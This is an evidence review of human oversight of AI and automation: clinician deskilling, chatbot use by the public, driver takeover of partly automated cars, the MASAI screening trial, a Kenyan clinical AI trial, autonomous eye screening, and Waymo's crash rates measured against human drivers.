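If software finds the polyps, doctors may get less practice at finding them unaided. Budzyń and colleagues reported the best-known evidence for such a loss of skill in 2025. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres started using it at the end of 2021. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

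A fall of six points matters to patients, because an adenoma that a doctor misses may become a cancer. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have caused the fall. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The results with AI also suggest that something besides loss of skill contributed. Doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in about 25 per cent of patients, less than they had found without it in the first. Loss of skill alone would hardly explain that, unless the software was of little use. A change in the patients or the workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

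Even if AI was the cause, three months is too short to tell whether doctors had lost a skill or had just stopped concentrating when the software was off. Concentration might return within days if the centre withdrew the software. To settle this, researchers would have to randomise doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, then test them all more than once without it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin fairly describe the long-term loss of skill as "poorly quantified".

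### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients who consult a language model at home have no clinician to check its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well 1,298 British adults did in this situation. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Each participant played the patient in up to two of them, naming possible conditions and choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever other source they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

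When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The group without a chatbot did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases, while people did so in about 43 per cent, with or without a chatbot. Most people who chose wrongly underestimated the urgency.

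A relevant condition came up in only about 69 per cent of the conversations, about 26 percentage points below the models' performance when given the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The rest of the drop in performance came when users chose which conditions to keep. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

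The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a person reading a script and would have more reason to keep asking questions, but fear and pain could make a real patient's account less complete. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. More knowledge alone would not close the gap, because the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition nearly every time. Closing it would also require better questions from the model and a way to make its most important advice harder to overlook.

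Developers cannot tell from the usual tests how well people will do with a model. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's score on medical examination questions and how well people did when using it. They also tested patients simulated by another language model, who did better than the real participants and whose results only weakly predicted the human ones.

Trained professionals can still use a chatbot badly. In an experiment on diagnostic reasoning described by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, doctors with access to ChatGPT had a median score of 76, and doctors without it scored 74. ChatGPT alone scored about 92. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which doctors relied on a language model's diagnosis even when it was wrong. Doctors can therefore lose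 accuracy by ignoring good advice or by accepting bad advice, and telling them to trust the software less would fix only the second problem.

### Drivers who have to take over

Experimenters can measure how long drivers take to respond when a Level 3 car asks them to take over. In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. A real car at that speed would have covered 60 to 800 metres in that time.

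In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took just under three seconds on average to take back control from the car. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had a phone in their hands. But the average is a poor guide to whether a warning is long enough. If a car gives five seconds' notice and one driver in 20 needs eight, it will regularly hand control to someone who is not ready.

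Drivers can also take over quickly but badly. In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared warnings given five and seven seconds ahead. With the shorter warning, drivers acted sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. Braking without checking the mirrors may avoid the obstacle ahead but cause a collision with the car behind.

Level 2 systems are harder to supervise because they may give no warning when they make a mistake, so the driver has to notice it. In 2018, Victor and colleagues at Volvo and elsewhere tested this on a track, in a real car that drove itself very reliably while a person supervised. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and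 the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Many of them apparently expected the car to deal with the object.

This is a problem for driver monitoring, which uses sensors in the steering wheel or a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. These can detect a driver who is asleep or reading messages, and the reminders in Victor's experiment kept people looking ahead. But neither the sensors nor the camera can detect that an attentive driver expects the car to brake.

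Attention also changes over weeks, which a single simulator session can't capture. IIHS blames monotony and misplaced trust for lapses in attention, and its researchers have followed drivers on ordinary roads. In a 2021 study, people who drove a Volvo with Level 2 assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. In a 2024 study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and set off 3,858 attention warnings in a little over 12,000 miles. They learned to respond before a warning escalated. But over the month they also looked away and took their hands off the wheel more often just before and after the warnings, which suggests that they had learned how long they could ignore the road before the system reacted.

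These road studies had few participants and mostly compared the same people at different times, so they provide weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. But participants had time to form habits. In a simulator, a participant knows that something is likely to happen within the hour, and Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. A driver on the road may have gone months without a takeover, much like the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018. Simulators also remove the danger, and nobody knows how much more carefully people would watch if they could be hurt.

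Manufacturers were slow to apply what was already known. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems, including their monitoring and alerts. It rated 11 "poor", two "marginal", one "acceptable" and none "good".

### Hiding the advice, or showing doubt

Software could withhold the advice that is most likely to be wrong, so that people don't follow it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 scans, with and without AI. The AI made the clinicians more accurate overall, but automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the mistakes they made with it. The researchers modelled when the AI was likely to mislead people and estimated that hiding its advice in those cases would cut automation bias by 41.7 per cent.

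That estimate assumes that clinicians who see no advice perform as they would if the AI did not exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician saw three cases without AI and six with it. For half the clinicians, the software replaced most of its unreliable predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the conditions where its predictions were nearly always wrong.

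| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms among patients without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses among patients with it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the advice restored most of the lost accuracy. It helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants most, since wrong advice had lowered their accuracy by 21 points, compared with 6 for doctors. But clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments than they had without AI. Only the rise in missed treatments, about 35 per cent, was statistically significant.

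Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though all had passed a comprehension check. Others may have given too much weight to the conditions for which the software did show a prediction. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the software deferred. The three cases without AI always came first, so practice or boredom could account for part of the difference between them and the cases with AI.

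The test also favored the remedy because the researchers knew the right answers when they chose which predictions to hide. A real product has to guess which predictions are wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* uses a second model to do this in emergency triage, but its clinicians were simulated, so it cannot show how people would react to a missing prediction.

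Software could instead show its advice along with how uncertain it is. Helldin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator in 2013. Drivers who were shown the automation's level of certainty took over faster when they needed to, though they spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more is reasonable if the display is accurate. But when the display shows high certainty and the automation is wrong, those drivers may be in more danger than drivers without the display, because they have learned to look away when certainty is high.

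A simpler remedy is to make people think before they see the system's answer, for instance by asking a radiologist to record a rating first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that people liked the most effective designs least. Hospital staff may work around them. Few published recommendations come with this kind of evidence. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps the existing reviews, found that they mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether they work.

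### When a human check is worth having

Many hospitals and regulators rely on a "human in the loop", a person who can review or overrule the software. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls this more symbolic reassurance than real protection, partly because constraints at work prevent clinicians from questioning the output properly. The experiments support the narrower criticism that people catch some of the software's errors, but far fewer than their accuracy without it would suggest.

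Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions for useful oversight, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. These conditions help explain why an instruction to "supervise" works so differently across situations. A driver using a Level 2 system has full authority and can brake, but has perhaps two seconds to react. Someone using a chatbot at home has plenty of time and can ignore the advice, but lacks the knowledge to judge it. A nurse who must check 69 sepsis alerts to find one case may have the knowledge but not the time. A remote assistant, like the one who made an error in Austin, can judge a scene only from what the car sends.

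The four conditions come from a commentary and have not been tested in a trial. The behaviour of Victor's drivers also suggests that the conditions may not be enough, since those drivers knew the system's limits, were watching the road and could have braked. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals test directly how staff respond to incorrect advice, both before and after a product goes into use. For example, a hospital could include 50 old scans with deliberately wrong AI marks in a training session. If its radiologists corrected 30 of them, the hospital should assume that they would catch at most about 60 per cent of the software's errors on a busy day, however accurate they are when they read scans without it.

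## Clinical trials and field studies with patients

A randomised trial measures whether patients are better off with a product. Researchers assign patients at random to receive care with or without it, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. If the model misses cancers, the radiologists trust it too much and the clinic cannot keep up with recalls, the difference in outcomes between the groups reflects all three problems. A hospital can also plant wrong marks on old scans to learn how often its radiologists correct the software, but this doesn't show whether patients benefit, which also depends on who gets treated, how soon, and what the staff would have done without the product.

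A single difference in outcomes between trial groups does not show which step was at fault. A product that misleads doctors may still show no overall difference, because it also reminds them of things they had forgotten. The result applies only to the software version, alert threshold and kind of clinic in the trial.

Nobody has run a comparable trial of driverless cars. In principle, a ride-hailing app could assign each request at random to a driverless car or a human driver. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the RAND benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, researchers would need about 60 million miles in each group. Waymo covers almost that distance in three months, but somebody would have to pay human drivers to cover as many miles on the same streets, and the company would have to leave its software unchanged during the trial. Detecting a halving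 of deaths would require more than 4 billion miles in each group. Consent is a further difficulty, because pedestrians cannot decline to take part as patients can. Operators can get permits without a trial, so they have little reason to attempt one.

### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could be used to decide which examinations need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. Each woman was assigned after staff had taken her images, and neither she nor they knew which group she was in.

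The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they chose this cut-off because, in earlier tests on stored images, the top tenth had contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening found. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

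The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The table combines the detection results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

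| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The increase in cancers found is too large to put down to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent).

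The result for interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer of them, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. MASAI therefore did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20 per cent more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside that margin. This is still a good result for a method that saves nearly half the radiologists' readings.

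Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings (interval cancers). If most of the 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to needless treatment (overdiagnosis).

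Hernström and colleagues provide some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were *in situ* cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the lowest, least threatening grade. Results from later screening rounds would help settle the question. Until then, the higher sensitivity needs the same caution. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding a cancer that would never have caused harm still raises it.

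MASAI kept most of the human safeguards:

- A radiologist read every examination, even those with the lowest score.
- The software's marks stayed hidden until the radiologist reached the end of the reading, which limits automation bias. The risk score was visible from the start, however, and a low score could have made a radiologist less careful.
- Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
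- A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.
- When the software failed to process an examination, which happened 342 times or about once in 155, the woman's images went to the usual double reading.

The researchers also checked safety after 80,000 women had enrolled. They would have considered the method unsafe if it found 3 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for double reading. The threshold was low, since the AI group could have found two-fifths fewer cancers than double reading and still passed.

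These safeguards matter for anyone who wants to copy the method. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, and the trial's leader describes the change as little more than adding software to existing computer systems. But in MASAI, 16 radiologists did all the readings at one centre, on images from one manufacturer's machines, and most of them read thousands of mammograms a year. A region that has less experienced staff read alone, or drops the joint meetings, would be using a method the trial did not test.

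### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, provide much of Kenya's primary care. At 16 clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi, they can use AI Consult, an assistant built on the language model GPT-4o. It analyses the officer's notes during the consultation and gives advice and a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer may ignore.

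*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the assistant with 9,691 patients. The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers instead of the patients, because an officer who had learned something from the assistant would still know it when treating a patient without it. Research staff telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which officers had the assistant. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis.

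Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant. Adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the assistant group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585, so a clinic with unusually ill patients could distort the raw totals. The adjusted result could still be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, and any real benefit is probably smaller than that.

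The assistant did improve the officers' records. In a review of 2,000 consultations, officers who had it were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Better notes may or may not lead to better health, and 14 days is a short time to detect an effect on health.

The finding of harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of records from 2024. Physicians on the review panel rated 37 of the 115 recommendations as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Some errors arose from local conditions. For example, the model treated a blood oxygen level of 95 per cent as abnormal, although it is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Officers adopted 25 of the harmful recommendations fully and 42 partly, so 67 reached the final notes. The researchers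 followed up and found no patient who was harmed as a result.

The officers' own notes were a much more common source of risk. Before the assistant gave any advice, 547 of the 1,469 records already contained a safety concern, most often an unsuitable drug. After the advice, officers removed the risk completely in 67 consultations and partly in 51. (The paper's abstract describes all 118 as "fully mitigated", but its results give this breakdown.)

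Officers followed 58 per cent of the harmful advice, at least in part, while good advice reduced the risk in only 22 per cent of the records that had a risk. One possible reason is that following bad advice sometimes took no effort. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns, they found that the model had left something out in most of them, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already chosen.

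The review's and the trial's findings can both be correct, because several more things must happen before a harmful recommendation in the notes leads to a treatment failure. At the review's rates, 1,000 consultations would include about 46 in which harmful advice reached the notes and 80 in which the assistant reduced an existing risk. If one in 20 of each group changed the patient's outcome, the assistant would cause about 2 treatment failures and prevent 4. That net reduction of 2 failures is within the trial's estimated range, which runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but any small share would lead to the same conclusion.

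The two studies also examined different versions of the assistant. In 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice, and they may have done so mainly for difficult cases. The version in the trial ran automatically and had instructions to follow Kenyan guidelines. Even so, an expert panel that checked 1,000 of its red alerts judged 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

According to the trial's discussion section, the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm, and finding no difference does not establish equal safety. This is a better guide to the evidence than the abstract's statement that the assistant "was safe".

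### Eye screening with nobody reading the image

In Sweden and Kenya, a clinician made every decision, but screening for diabetic retinopathy can work without one. The disease damages the retina, often without symptoms until it threatens the patient's sight, so people with diabetes need regular checks. A staff member photographs the eyes, and software determines whether the patient should see a specialist.

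In 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial of the first such product, IDx-DR. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary-care practices, where staff took the photographs after a few hours' training. Experts at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software flagged 173 (87 per cent) of the 198 with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. The FDA authorised IDx-DR the same year.

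The pivotal trial took place in real clinics but was not randomised. Everyone had both tests, so the trial measured accuracy and could not show whether people kept their sight. IDx-DR missed 25 patients. Because nobody reads the image, a patient it wrongly clears might have to wait until the next screening for another chance at detection, whereas a radiologist in MASAI could overrule a low score.

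Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported in 2020 on how a similar system affected work in 11 Thai clinics. The software rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 photographs from the first six months for poor quality. Nurses were taking them in a hurry, often in rooms that they could not make dark enough. The software was designed to reject poor images, but the rejections burdened patients and nurses. Each one counted as a referral, so a patient with healthy eyes might have to travel to a distant hospital, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study for that reason. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

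Later field data are better. In 2022, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported results from 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme. The system detected 91 per cent of sight-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95 per cent of other patients, though specialists also reviewed the images as a precaution. In India, where a version of Google's system had screened about 600,000 people, researchers had experts regrade the images of about 4,500 patients. The researchers reported in 2025 that sensitivity for the most serious disease was 97 per cent and specificity was 96 per cent. Regrading a sample is a good way to monitor a product that works without a human reader, because otherwise nobody would see the cases it missed. It does not show whether the patients it flagged received treatment.

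In a small American trial in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomised 164 young people with diabetes to either immediate screening by autonomous AI or referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 83 in the other group. But only 16 of the 25 people the software flagged went on to see a specialist.

These figures suggest that the main benefit comes from convenience. A test that catches 87 per cent of cases and reaches everyone would flag 87 of every 100 people with the disease. If 64 per cent of those then see a specialist, as in Wolf's trial, about 56 get care. A specialist who never misses a case but sees only 22 per cent of patients would find 22. This rough comparison mixes adults with young people, but it shows why an imperfect product can help where few people get tested, though it could make care worse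 where most patients already see a specialist every year.

### Few trials measure patients' health

Most products have much less evidence behind them. A study in *PLOS Digital Health*, described in TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026), searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The FDA had cleared most of them on evidence that they were similar to an existing product. The study linked 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, and 12 of those had results in a peer-reviewed journal. Only three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Companies led 32 of the 34 trials, most of which measured accuracy.

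The true number of trials may be somewhat higher. The researchers searched a database of medical papers and followed links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a foreign trial of a product cleared in the United States. Even if they missed nine trials of patient outcomes for every one they found, about 98 per cent of the devices would have none. Some devices hardly need such a trial, since a program that only sharpens an image may be adequately tested on images, but the need is greater for a program that decides who gets treated.

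Researchers have published far more papers on language models but have run few trials of them. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 clinical studies of these models. Of those studies, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials.

Published studies also often omit important safety information. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of 11 studies, found only two with an advance plan for monitoring adverse events. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the software or overrode it. Without that figure, a trial that finds no benefit is hard to interpret, because the advice may have been poor or the clinicians may have ignored good advice.

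### Why trials miss rare harms

Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, a review of 19 trials, the median trial had 335 participants. If half of them used the AI product and none suffered a serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 56, by the rule of three.

The Kenyan trial was nearly 30 times as large, but it recorded only six deaths. If the assistant caused one extra death in every 10,000 patients, there would most likely be no extra deaths among the 4,693 patients in its group. A trial would need about a million patients in each group to distinguish such an effect from the deaths that occur anyway. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting even modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend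 the trial. Yet a risk of 1 in 10,000 would matter if the assistant advised on millions of consultations a year.

Trials also leave out some of the patients whom bad advice could harm most. The Kenyan trial, for example, excluded those who needed immediate emergency treatment. A delayed cancer diagnosis would rarely come to light within 14 days.

Adding patients to a trial does little to reveal common-cause failures, such as those from a faulty update or a new scanner. The number of updates, machines and clinics matters more. MASAI had more than 53,000 women in its AI group but used only one version of the software and one manufacturer's machines, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work if either changed.

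The Kenyan trial had one mild fault of this kind. A configuration error in the records system gave some officers in the comparison group access to the assistant, which affected 45 consultations before staff corrected it. An error that switched off the red alerts could have spread in the same way, and the officers might have taken the lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong.

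## Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo's cars cover about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver, which is enough to count harms too rare for a clinical trial to detect. To judge whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, researchers compare the two groups' crash rates, meaning crashes per mile driven. Much of the dispute over driverless cars is about how to calculate the human rate.

### Crashes, miles and a human benchmark

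American crash counts for driverless cars come from reports required by the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The companies it names must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so they can't leave out a crash because the system switched off just before it.

Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial damage, such as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), operators still report every crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes only if the damage will probably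 exceed $1,000, if the driverless car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.

If a driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the crash therefore no longer appears in the data. NHTSA dropped such cases because they seldom helped its investigators, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A fall in reports after June 2025 is not evidence of safer driving. Robotaxis may also seem to cause a larger share of crashes, because the order still covers minor crashes in which a robotaxi hit something.

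Data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, which are far less complete. NHTSA estimates that drivers fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes and at least 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property. Researchers can scale up the human figures to allow for this, or compare only crashes that are less likely to go unreported, such as those that set off an airbag.

The human crash rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, those 200 miles include one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by miles makes people look nearly twice as safe as they are.

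A fair comparison of crash rates also requires miles driven in similar places and on similar roads. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven or how many they operate. It warns that a company with more crashes may have driven many more miles.

### Waymo's 271.3 million miles

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. Up to the end of June 2026, it had 0.67 crashes per million miles in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, was reported injured, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected at the human rate, or 82 per cent fewer.

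| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark over the same distance | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The confidence intervals account for chance, because the same cars would probably not have exactly 182 injury crashes if they drove another 271.3 million miles. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, gives a range of about 157 to 210 for that count. Dividing each end by the benchmark's 1,023 crashes and subtracting the result from 1 gives the interval for the reduction. The calculation can treat the benchmark as fixed because it comes from billions of miles of human driving.

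The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes, but the interval is fairly narrow because 58 were expected. The count may rise because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 per cent.

The intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo scales up the number of injury crashes for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent that go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this correction, the benchmark falls to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction falls to 74 per cent. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still shows an 82 per cent reduction.

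Waymo's count may also miss some injury crashes. The company says it must report every crash with an alleged injury, but since June 2025 the order has not quite required this. If another car lightly hits a Waymo and someone complains of a sore neck without going to hospital, Waymo need not report the crash unless the damage passes $1,000 or another criterion applies. Such crashes are probably few. Even if the true number of injury crashes were twice the reported one, Waymo would have had 64 per cent fewer than the benchmark.

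The reduction varies greatly by crash type. By June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. It had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that never runs a red light avoids many intersection collisions, but it has less control over whether the driver behind it brakes in time.

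An earlier peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

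### The insurers' count

In July 2026, IIHS published a comparison that used a different method. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 crash records from all companies between 2021 and 2024. They merged duplicates and removed incidents on private property, incidents with the automation off, and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known name.

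The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of them, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. The researchers compared these 64 with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways for both.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
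| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 per cent. The overall human rate depends mostly on where people drove, and more than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the reduction only slightly, to 67 per cent. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

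The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes in about half a million miles. Waymo's true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. With one fewer crash, the result would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 4 per cent higher. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison showed 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

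The San Francisco figure is based on more crashes, but it compares driving in different areas. Waymo drove mainly in the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. If driving in the dense city is riskier, as Waymo's research on location suggests, the 35 per cent reduction understates the benefit there.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which incidents a person would have reported, and that judgement is subjective. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved a driverless Waymo. If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83 per cent higher than the human one, which is why headlines that compare every robotaxi scrape with police statistics are misleading. But Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers were wrong about at least 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected.

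The researchers checked their judgments by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 16 per cent of the incidents they had rejected, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of the "yes" cases. If 16 per cent of Waymo's rejected incidents should have been counted, Waymo would still have had 44 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers.

Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, but the IIHS data show no sign that abrupt braking makes Waymo's cars more likely than others to be struck. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Collisions with cyclists were the only type of crash with a higher rate than for human drivers, and that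 rate is based on three collisions.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo employees wrote most of the favourable studies. Waymo defends the studies by pointing to peer review and to its published data files, which let outsiders match each crash to a federal report. The IIHS study is more independent because insurers paid for it and its authors judged the crashes themselves, but it still relies on Waymo's crash descriptions and mileage. Two of its authors had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. However, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to account for an 82 per cent reduction.

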